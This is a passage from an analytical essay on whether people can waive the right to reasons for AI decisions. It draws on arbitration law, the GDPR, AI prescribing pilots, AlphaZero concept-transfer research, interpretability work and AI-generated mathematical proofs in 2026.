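Companies in a dispute often use arbitration, in which they appoint a private decision-maker instead of going to court. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, drafted a Model Law on arbitration for countries to adopt. Under Article 31, the decision-maker's award must state its reasons unless the parties have agreed that none are needed or have settled. England's *Arbitration Act 1996* has nearly the same rule in section 52.

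In England, parties who agree to do without reasons also lose the chance to appeal on a point of law under section 69. They can still challenge the award under section 68 for a serious irregularity that causes substantial injustice, such as fraud or a failure to deal with an issue they raised. The court hearing the challenge can order the arbitrators to give reasons detailed enough for it to decide.

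In London shipping disputes, companies that waive reasons still receive some. *Reasons*, from the London Maritime Arbitrators Association (LMAA), explains that the arbitrators issue a separate confidential document outlining why they decided as they did. The parties cannot use it to appeal on a point of law but may be able to use it to show a serious irregularity, so they mainly give up the appeal. The default also affects how many awards include reasons. Under the LMAA's 2002 terms, awards came without reasons unless a party asked for them in time, and many awards had none. The 2021 terms reversed the default, and the association expects many more awards to include reasons as a result.

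Someone who uses the General Data Protection Regulation's exception for explicit consent keeps several rights. Under Article 22, she can still ask for a person to intervene, put her point of view and contest the automated decision. She also keeps the right to an explanation that the court upheld in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, would go further and allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models, so people could not consent to decisions by opaque ones.

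In most of these cases, someone still has the reasons. The doctor knows what the test showed, and the arbitrators know why they ruled for the shipowner. A patient who changes her mind next week can ask the doctor. If the hospital used an opaque system, the doctor has no reasons to give her, so she cannot reverse the waiver. People can validly make irreversible choices, including to have surgery, but the existing waivers support waiving reasons for an opaque system's decision less than they first seem to.

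### What people agree to when AI is involved

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced an "AI arbitrator" in late 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided from documents alone. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both sides must opt in. After they check the AI's summary of their arguments, it drafts an award that cites the evidence. A human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues the final award. The AAA says that in early tests the process was 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper than ordinary arbitration.

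The parties therefore keep their right to reasons but agree that software may write the first draft. They never see that draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it or simply signed it, as a hurried benefits official might. Few companies seem eager to try the tool. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

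Agreeing to arbitration does not mean agreeing to let AI decide. In 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an award in a dispute over about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because the arbitrator had relied heavily on rulings and legal writings that an AI system had made up. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports the court's view that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make and explain the decision. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Its ruling suggests that parties who want to give up the right to a human's own reasons must at least say so specifically.

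In Utah, AI systems have begun to prescribe medicine. One, from Doctronic, renews prescriptions for $4. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and about 10% after that. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, from $4.99 a month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

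These pilots involve a different kind of waiver. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a twelve-month contract between state agencies and Nolla, in which the state relaxes some of its own rules. Patients are not parties to it, so it cannot by itself waive anything they are owed. It preserves legal remedies for users who suffer physical harm, but that does not help someone who only wants to know why the AI refused to treat her. The stakes are fairly low, though, because Nolla's AI chooses from a short list of creams and similar treatments, and a patient who wants an explanation can see a doctor if she can afford one.

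### When saying no costs too much

Many people agree to unexplained decisions because they need what is being offered. If accepting such a decision is the only way to get a disability benefit, a claimant may agree only because she needs the money. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the organisation is a public authority. The AAA's tool could run into the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects the tool to spread eventually to consumer and employment law, where the weaker party often signs a standard contract long before any dispute.

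A defender of waiver can reply that a bad alternative doesn't always make consent invalid. A cancer patient whose only alternative is death can still consent to surgery. But her surgeon did not cause the cancer, whereas the agency sets the terms of both routes. Suppose its officials take six weeks to decide a claim. If the agency adds a system that answers in a day and keeps the six-week route, claimants gain an option. If it moves most of the officials to other work and the wait grows to nine months, nearly everyone will choose the system to avoid the wait, including people who want reasons.

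So the agency should at least keep the route that gives reasons as good as it was before the system was introduced. Even then, a claimant who cannot pay next month's rent may be unable to wait six weeks. The agency could make her choice much freer by paying her a provisional benefit while an official considers the claim.

### Agreeing before the result

People who waive the right to reasons have to do so before they know whether they will want reasons. If the decision goes against them, they may find that they gave up the only thing that could have helped them.

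Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that consent itself requires later explanations. When someone consents to an automated decision, the company can describe the system only in general terms, because nobody yet knows what it will do in her case. She therefore has to trust the company about things neither of them can foresee. Kim and Routledge think this trust is reasonable only if the company is ready to explain itself afterwards, both to people it has harmed and to people deciding whether to keep trusting it.

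They use the example of Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple credit card in 2019. Her husband got a credit limit twenty times hers, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Nothing she read before applying could have prepared her for this, and without an explanation she could not tell whether anyone had treated her unfairly or what needed correcting.

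If Kim and Routledge are right, nobody can validly consent to an automated decision while giving up later explanations, because the consent depends on those explanations. But their argument is mainly about companies that keep using people's data in ways nobody predicted. The patient with the shadow on her lung agrees to one use of one scan, and she knows how often the system misses a cancer. She can reasonably accept the remaining uncertainty, just as people buy insurance without knowing whether they will ever claim. Regretting her choice later would not show that she made it badly.

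The argument is much stronger against a waiver buried in general terms, or one that a person gives without seeing error rates for people in her position. In English law, an agreement that one side will pay arbitration costs whatever happens is valid only if the parties make it after the dispute has arisen (*Arbitration Act 1996*, section 60). Lawmakers could similarly let an agency ask for a waiver only after the claimant has a particular claim and has seen her file. She still wouldn't know the result, so the agency should also let anyone who loses ask an official to decide the claim afresh.

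### Reasons that other people need

The first premise of the patient's argument was that the hospital owes its explanation only to her. That premise is often false for public decisions. When an agency explains why it refused one claim, other claimants learn how it interprets the rules, and journalists and courts can notice when it misinterprets them. If the agency owes its explanations mainly to the community, as Lazar thinks, an individual who waives her right to reasons releases it from only part of its duty.

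A right held by one person can depend on other people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Joseph Raz's example of journalists, who have a right to protect their sources because the public needs an independent press. If a journalist could sell this right to the government, she could give up something that mainly benefits her readers.

The best reply for a defender of waivers is that the public can get what it needs without reasons in every case. Auditors could publish error rates, and officials could decide a random sample of claims with full reasons. The sample has to be random because people who refuse to waive their right to reasons may differ from other claimants, so their cases alone could give a misleading picture of how the agency treats everyone.

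English law already tolerates some loss to the public when parties give up reasons. Courts may hear an appeal from an arbitration that raises a question of general public importance if the arbitrators' answer is open to serious doubt. But two companies that agree to do without reasons also rule out this appeal, so other businesses may never get a ruling on a standard contract clause. That may be acceptable in a private dispute over money, but it would be much harder to accept for a criminal conviction, which under *Taxquet* the public must also be able to understand.

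### How a free choice could unravel

One person's waiver can also make it harder for others to keep getting reasons. Suppose job applicants range evenly in ability from 0 to 100, and each knows her own score. They can choose to be assessed by an AI, which measures ability exactly but gives no reasons, or by a manager, who gives reasons but cannot tell applicants apart. The manager therefore rates each applicant as the average of those who choose him. Every applicant would accept a rating up to 10 points lower in return for reasons.

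If everyone starts on the reasons track, its average is 50, so anyone above 60 does better by switching. Once they leave, the average falls to 30, and everyone above 40 wants to switch. Then it falls to 20, and everyone above 30 wants to switch. This continues until only applicants below 20 remain. At the start, 60% of applicants preferred to have reasons, but only 20% end up with them.

Economists call this process *unraveling*. The legal scholar Scott Peppet used the idea in a 2011 article to argue that privacy can collapse even when disclosure is voluntary, because people with good records reveal them until others assume that anyone who stays silent has a bad one.

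Real managers can tell applicants apart to some extent. Let *w* be the weight the manager gives to an applicant's own ability, with the remaining 1 − *w* going to the average for the track, and let *r* be the number of points she would give up for reasons. An applicant of ability *q* switches if

(1 − *w*)(*q* − average) > *r*

Switching stops when those who remain have abilities between 0 and *t*. Their average is *t*/2, so

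*t* = 2*r* / (1 − *w*)

With *r* = 10, *t* is 20 when the manager learns nothing (*w* = 0) and 40 when *w* is 0.5. When *w* is 0.8, *t* reaches 100 and nobody switches. The choice is therefore stable if the reasoned assessment is nearly as accurate as the AI, but it collapses if the accuracy gap is large, which is also what makes waiver attractive.

A defender might see nothing wrong with this result, since strong applicants get the assessment they deserve and weaker ones had no right to benefit from an employer's ignorance. But a strong applicant who insists on reasons as a matter of principle now looks like one of the weakest people applying. Most of the others have given up reasons only because keeping them would make them look weak.

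An employer could prevent some of this by having someone else administer both tracks and pass on the results without revealing which track each applicant chose. That would remove the bad signal, but a more accurate assessment would still be an advantage. The only sure way to keep reasons available in a competition may be to give them to everyone and let no one waive the right, just as minimum-wage laws stop workers from underbidding one another.

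### Who can reasonably waive

Waiving the right to reasons seems defensible if the person could instead get a decision that comes with reasons, the decision-maker has not made that option worse, and she agrees to this particular decision after seeing the relevant error rates. She should be able to get a fresh human decision afterwards where that is possible. Other people who need the reasons must have an adequate substitute for them, and her choice must not count against her or against those who choose differently.

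| Person | Reasoned alternative | Who else needs the reasons | Asking for reasons looks bad | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Usually | Few people | No | Defensible |
| Commercial litigant | Ordinary arbitration | Some other businesses | Slightly | Defensible |
| Job applicant | Only if the employer offers one | Other applicants and regulators | Yes | Rarely defensible |
| Criminal defendant | Trial, often at a price | The public | Possibly | Not defensible |

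Commercial litigants come closest to meeting all the conditions. Both companies have lawyers, and if either refuses to give up reasons, they have an ordinary arbitration. The best time to ask them is a little unclear. After a dispute arises, they know more about what they are giving up, but a company that insists on reasons may seem to expect defeat. If they agree when they sign the contract, neither knows which side of a dispute it will be on.

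Criminal defendants are harder to classify than the table suggests, because American defendants already waive many of their rights. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that 97% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant who chooses a federal trial without a jury gets specific findings of fact only if one of the parties asks for them beforehand. One might conclude that a defendant could also agree to an unexplained verdict from a highly accurate machine.

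A defendant who pleads guilty gives up a trial, but there is still a reason for the conviction, since he admits the crime and the judge must find some factual basis for the plea. An AI that people cannot understand could convict a man who says he is innocent, and nobody could say what showed his guilt. Pleas also show what can happen when people may trade a right away. Defendants who insist on a trial and lose often receive longer sentences than those who plead guilty, so an innocent person may have good reason to give up his trial.

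The case of the woman with the bad back falls between those of the patient and the job applicant. Nobody competes with her for the benefit, so her claim should not look weaker because others choose the system, but she has only one agency to apply to. She could reasonably choose the system if the agency keeps its six-week route, pays her in the meantime and lets an official reconsider any refusal. Waivers could then justify offering the system, but not replacing the officials with it, because the agency would still need enough of them for everyone who did not choose the system.

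## AI judgments that rest on concepts people do not have

So far, the woman with the bad back has received no reasons because nobody knows why the system refused her. Suppose engineers trace the refusal to a feature of her file that matches no diagnosis, symptom or anything else doctors have a word for. That feature is a *machine-only concept*, a pattern that a system uses in its judgments and for which people have no word or idea.

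A system can be better than people without having any such concepts. Its advantage over the agency's officials might come from any of four things:

1. *A familiar concept, applied better.* The system connects her relapse with the date of the physiotherapist's report, which a tired official might fail to do.
2. *A new concept that people can learn.* The system picks out a way of recovering from back injuries that nobody had named, but that most people recognise after a few examples.
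3. *A new concept that only experts can learn.* Specialists in back pain come to recognise the pattern after long practice, but claimants never do.
4. *A pattern too large to be anyone's concept.* The system relies on thousands of weak associations among dates, phrases and prescriptions, and they do not reduce to anything simpler.

If the system only applies familiar concepts better than people do, the agency may be able to state its reasons in ordinary words. Even systems that learn without human examples can have many familiar concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. This does not prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves, since a network can contain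 information that has no effect on its output.

### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two complaints that people often confuse. A model can be inscrutable, like the opaque systems discussed so far, or it can be *nonintuitive*, meaning that people can follow its rules but cannot make sense of why they work. In an example they borrow from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, marketers decide which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit she eats for breakfast. Anyone could apply that rule, but the connection between fruit and shoes is mystifying.

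An interpretable model can therefore leave a claimant as puzzled as an opaque one. Suppose the agency used a points score that deducted three points from claims posted on a Tuesday, because such claims had more often turned out to be invalid. The claimant could add up her score and still not know why Tuesday mattered.

Selbst and Barocas think that credit laws and explanation tools deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Once people can see a rule, they normally judge it by intuition. This works when the rule is obviously good or bad, but it fails for what Selbst and Barocas consider the most valuable product of machine learning, "true patterns that exceed human imagination". Requiring rules to rest on causes instead of correlations would not solve this, because the real causes of people's behaviour can be just as strange.

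They recommend that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. An auditor could then judge whether the agency had been careful. But the documents would mostly explain why the model was built the way it was, and the claimant would still not know why Tuesday counted against her.

Selbst and Barocas also mention features with no equivalent in human thought, but they were less worried about these. In 2018, most systems that decided things like credit used features that experts had chosen, such as length of employment. That practice is less reassuring when a system reads a claimant's whole file and finds its own features.

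### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides the most direct test of whether people can learn a concept that only a machine had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network turns the position into a list of numbers. Researchers searched some of these layers for concepts, including one that produces 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, meaning a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the numbers is higher when the concept is present. They accept that this method misses any concept AlphaZero stores in a more complicated way.

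They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in its training. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, chooses one and rejects others. Let *z⁺ₜ* be the list of numbers after *t* moves of the chosen continuation, and *z⁻ₜ* the list after *t* moves of a rejected one. The researchers then looked for the weights *v* that

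minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v* · *z⁻ₜ* for every *t*

Here *v* · *z* is the weighted total, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen continuation as in the rejected one. When AlphaZero chooses a continuation because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The weights cannot all be zero, since that would satisfy the inequality without describing anything. Finding the weights is a *convex optimisation* problem, which computers can solve reliably because any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best overall.

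Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, using some of those positions for training and others for testing. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original concepts.

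The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

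| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The experiment was small, and nobody tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. However, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

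*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises a more basic doubt about whether people lack these concepts at all. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. Chess players have long known the idea of provoking a weakness. It works especially well here because White can give up the queen a few moves later, which leads to a good position if the pawn has moved and a lost one if it hasn't. The grandmaster may have known the concept but not calculated far enough to see that it applied.

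This objection explains the early failures better than the later improvement, because a few worked solutions are unlikely to make a world-class player calculate much further ahead. But it suggests that people sometimes seem to lack a concept when they actually lack computing power. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues agree that people cannot acquire a machine's computing power, but they think people can learn ideas that this power helped to discover.

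Nobody could say exactly what the grandmasters had learned. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. They admit that this description may be incomplete, and that it is unclear what makes the examples a single concept for AlphaZero. Still, the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Learning of this kind is enough for winning games, but if a benefits official learned to recognise invalid claims this way, her knowledge would be tacit, like the fire lieutenant's, and she could explain a refusal no better than the system can.

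### Giving a pattern a name

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) put into words a pattern that a machine had found in American judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, judges must base these decisions on the risk each defendant poses. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict the decisions, and from the defendant's mug shot alone it accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation.

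The researchers claimed that a defendant's face helps predict whether a judge will jail them. They did not claim that it reveals who will commit a crime. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention and the quarter with the lowest, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Age, sex, race, skin colour and facial features already known to psychologists, such as how trustworthy a face looks, did not explain the result. When people looked at pairs of mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed, they were right only 51.4% of the time.

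To find out what the network was responding to, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network that generates realistic faces. They altered a face to raise or lower its predicted chance of detention while changing as little else as possible. They then showed pairs of these faces to online workers, who guessed which one had the higher prediction and learned after each guess whether they were right. The workers' accuracy rose to nearly 70%, and many independently described one face as better groomed.

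Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers next made pairs of faces that were equally well groomed, and the workers noticed that one face was heavier or wider. Judges had jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the difference for heavy faces was 7 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

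The study relied on independent workers because researchers who look at altered faces may see what they expect to see. The study does not prove that grooming or a heavy face caused judges to release anyone. In a further experiment, though, people acting as judges were more likely to jail a defendant whose face the researchers had made thinner or less well groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that in other cases people may not be able to put a network's discovery into words.

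Naming the pattern made it possible to judge it. A defendant could not say whether an unnamed pattern in the pixels was a good reason to jail him, but he can easily object once he knows that a thin face counted against him. The researchers tentatively conclude that the influence of faces reflects judges' mistakes rather than real differences in risk. A benefits agency that named its system's patterns might likewise find that some were indefensible. That possibility is a reason to name them, but it may also discourage the agency from trying.

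Some patterns in medical images have been harder to name. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google showed that a neural network could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, and that differences in body size and bone density did not explain this ability. Sex and race are familiar concepts, but the clues the networks used to identify them have no name. If a network can recognise race in this way, race might also affect its diagnoses without any doctor noticing.

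### Coining new words

People could invent names for patterns that have none. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend doing this systematically. They point out that familiar labels can mislead. If researchers call a feature that tends to respond to cheerful text "sentiment", they will assume it matches what people mean by the word. A new word would remind them that it may not.

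One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe anything if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues mostly concede this, but ask how well anyone could communicate if they had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Long descriptions are a problem for researchers who discuss a concept every day, but less so for a claimant who receives one letter. She could put up with a long description as long as she could understand it. Another objection is that machines' concepts will become more like ours as the machines improve, but Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, since those systems will do things that people don't yet know how to do.

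Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later taught new words to a language model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers until requests containing the word produced a particular kind of answer, such as a one-sentence answer. Then they asked the model what the word meant. To check its description, they replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

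Hewitt and colleagues tried this with seven qualities, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the intended ones, and the model's longer descriptions closed 83%. But some of the synonyms it offered were bizarre, such as "lack" for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, it cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because machines respond to them as if they had a meaning that people would never give them.

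This result is a reason to doubt that a system can translate its own concepts for people. "Lack" partly passed the test because it made the answers shorter, but a person who read the word would learn nothing about their length. The benefits system might likewise produce a word that reliably led other copies of the system to refuse claims but meant nothing to the claimant. The seven qualities were also ordinary human ideas that the researchers had chosen, and these are easier to describe than a pattern nobody has a word for. As Hewitt and colleagues point out in their earlier paper, it is possible to refer to a concept without understanding it.

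### Whether a concept could be beyond human understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether there could be ways of thinking that people can never understand. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argues that the idea of a completely alien conceptual scheme, or way of sorting experience into categories, makes no sense. He identifies schemes with languages, and treats languages that people can translate into each other as sharing one scheme. A completely alien scheme would then need a language that we could not translate at all.

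To recognise sounds as speech, however, we have to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could do that without translating what the speaker says. So we could never have good evidence both that something was a language and that none of it could be translated. The same problem arises if we rely on an interpreter. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells us that he translates Plutonian. We would have to ask how we know he is translating, and whether we have understood his Saturnian correctly.

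Davidson accepts that languages can differ in parts, but thinks we can make sense of these differences only against a shared background. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) replies that his argument rests on an equivocation, and builds counterexamples from his own work.

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may extend beyond anything people could conceive. He imagines people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could never grasp some truths, and they would be wrong to conclude that no such truths existed. The rest of us may be in the same position with other truths. Nagel accuses Davidson of making what exists depend on what we can interpret.

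The two views may be easier to reconcile than they seem. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* suggests that a truth might be expressible in our language and still be beyond our understanding, just as a child may know every word in a sentence without grasping what it states. This describes a large neural network well. Engineers can write down every addition and multiplication it performs, using symbols any student knows, but nobody can understand the whole computation.

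Davidson's argument is about speakers, so it may not apply to the benefits system. But it suggests that the agency should hesitate to call the system's concepts untranslatable. The system's decisions match those of senior assessors on most files, which gives people many shared judgments to use in working out how it handles the others. If no one could interpret part of the process, the agency would have little basis for calling that part a reason for the output rather than a cause of it.

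If Nagel is right, a pattern can be real and relevant even if no person will ever understand it. The agency would then be wrong to dismiss an accurate judgment just because no one understood it. But this shows only that the judgment may be true, whereas the claimant is asking the agency to justify it to her.

### Refusing a benefit because of a nameless pattern

A consideration justifies a decision to someone only if that person can see it as counting in favour of the decision. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* likewise separates explanations meant to justify a decision from explanations with other aims. A concept that only the AI uses can explain what caused a refusal, and can even be excellent evidence that the refusal was correct, without justifying it to the person refused.

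Suppose engineers find a pattern in the claimant's file that nobody can describe, and call it P. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Senior assessors carefully examine 1,000 other people whose files show P and find that 970 of them can stand for twenty minutes. The agency checks that P is not a stand-in for race, income or the clinic that sent the form, and the law allows such evidence. The agency then writes to her: "Your file shows P, and 97% of people with P can stand for twenty minutes."

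This letter is better than one that gives only the system's error rate, because the agency could not have sent the same letter to everyone. She can also see why 97% matters. But she relies entirely on P's track record, because she cannot see what P has to do with standing up.

This matters most if she is one of the 30 people in 1,000 who show P but cannot stand for that long. When the agency cited the physiotherapist's report, she knew what would make her an exception, such as a relapse after the report or a mix-up of patients, but she does not know what would make her an exception to P. Her relapse might be irrelevant, or the system might already have taken it into account.

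If P is too large to be anyone's concept, no one can examine the claimant and argue on her behalf that P was misleading in her case. The agency could reply that people often accept reasons they don't understand. A patient may not know why a raised enzyme level points to liver disease, for example. But her doctor does, and can check whether a new medicine raised it instead. A specialist who had learned to recognise P could do the same for the claimant, even if P proved difficult to explain to her.

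Her lawyer could still ask the engineers to change parts of the file and see when P disappears, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan altered faces. If correcting a typing error made P disappear, she would have a strong appeal. But if P disappeared only after hundreds of small changes, she would know more about what caused the refusal and still not see why any of it counted against her.

The agency may not need to rely on P. It could treat P as a reason to investigate further and have an assessor test on several days how long she can stand. If she managed twenty minutes each time, the agency could refuse her claim for a reason she could understand and dispute.

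That solution fails when the direct evidence is inconclusive. Her pain may come and go so unpredictably that the assessors still disagree after several visits. P might then be the best evidence available, and ignoring it would mean paying some people who do not qualify or refusing some who do. If the agency refuses her because of P, it may well be right about her back, but it will have to admit that it cannot give her a reason she could recognise as a reason.

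## Whether laypeople can still understand explanations of highly capable systems

A highly capable system need not rely on nameless patterns like P. It might use only familiar ideas but connect them in ways that few people could have worked out for themselves. The woman with the bad back would then need somebody to explain the refusal to her, and the explanation might achieve any of four things:

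1. *Being persuaded.* She comes to believe that the agency was right to refuse her.
2. *Checking the result.* She, or someone she has good grounds to trust, establishes that the refusal was correct, perhaps without learning why.
3. *Knowing the main reasons.* She knows which considerations mattered most and how they support the refusal.
4. *Following the whole route.* She can trace every step from her file to the refusal.

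The second premise of the argument against opaque systems requires that the claimant know the main reasons that led to the refusal, in terms she can understand. She isn't owed a full account, since nobody expects officials to explain every step in their reasoning. But persuading her is not enough, because a false account could do that. Checking the result is not enough either, because she could learn that the refusal was correct and still not know why.

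People can even follow every step of an explanation without knowing the main reasons for its conclusion. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls studying a difficult handwritten proof as a new graduate student in 1985 for many hours, until he felt he had checked every step. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none to offer. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. A claimant who received a printout of a system's calculations would be no better off than Fortnow was, even if she could read it.

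### What mathematicians understood in 2026

People can be certain of a mathematical result and still have much to understand about it. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it can determine whether the proof is correct before anyone understands it.

In late October 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a Lean proof. The hypothesis is about a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether there is a way to label *n* statements true or false that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements. According to the hypothesis, there is some number *c* greater than zero such that every method of solving the problem takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the running time of the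 AI's method. Leaving out constants and a smaller factor, it is

2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

As *n* grows, log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is. A patient layperson can follow this much, and so understand what the AI refuted, without understanding how its method works.

By Wednesday of that week, two experts, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof, and Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. Fortnow had not verified the refutation himself but thought it safe to accept. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. By then Siggy (2026), in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, had outlined the argument on a blog that also covers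 philosophy and origami. But Siggy has a doctorate in physics, so this doesn't show that most people could follow it.

The Unique Games Conjecture was harder to understand. It concerns lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, such as *x* − *y* = 3, where only the remainder after division by some large prime number matters. The conjecture is that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that no fast method exists unless there is one for a large family of famously difficult problems.

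OpenAI published an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, in a release of 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, but she found the paper proving it impossible to read without help from AI. When she asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra what the central construction was supposed to guarantee, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

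Moshkovitz then spent nearly all her time on the proof for several weeks, working with Astra and with other leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October, she probably understood the proof as well as anyone did, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Podcast about the Topic*. She could give a two-hour talk setting out her "mental map" of it to theorists who already knew the field.

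*What the Machine Invented* (2026) briefly explains one of the main reasons behind an AI's proof by contrasting it with earlier work. Earlier researchers had hoped to overcome an obstacle with more complicated tests, but could not fit those tests into a full proof. The AI's proof keeps the test simple and changes the random noise that goes with it. Nobody could check the proof from this summary, but a specialist could see where the new idea is.

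Like the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves, these experts were already among the best in the world at their subject when they learned from AI. Even they may have to accept a result before they understand it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum games that OpenAI's model has now strengthened. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but he expects to need some time to digest it.

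Mathematicians have begun to reward and test understanding separately from correctness, because a correct paper no longer shows that its authors understand it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal of human understanding, and proposes academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is a natural one to try. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its committee said AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theorists wants hiring committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand their own papers, for example by having them give a blackboard talk.

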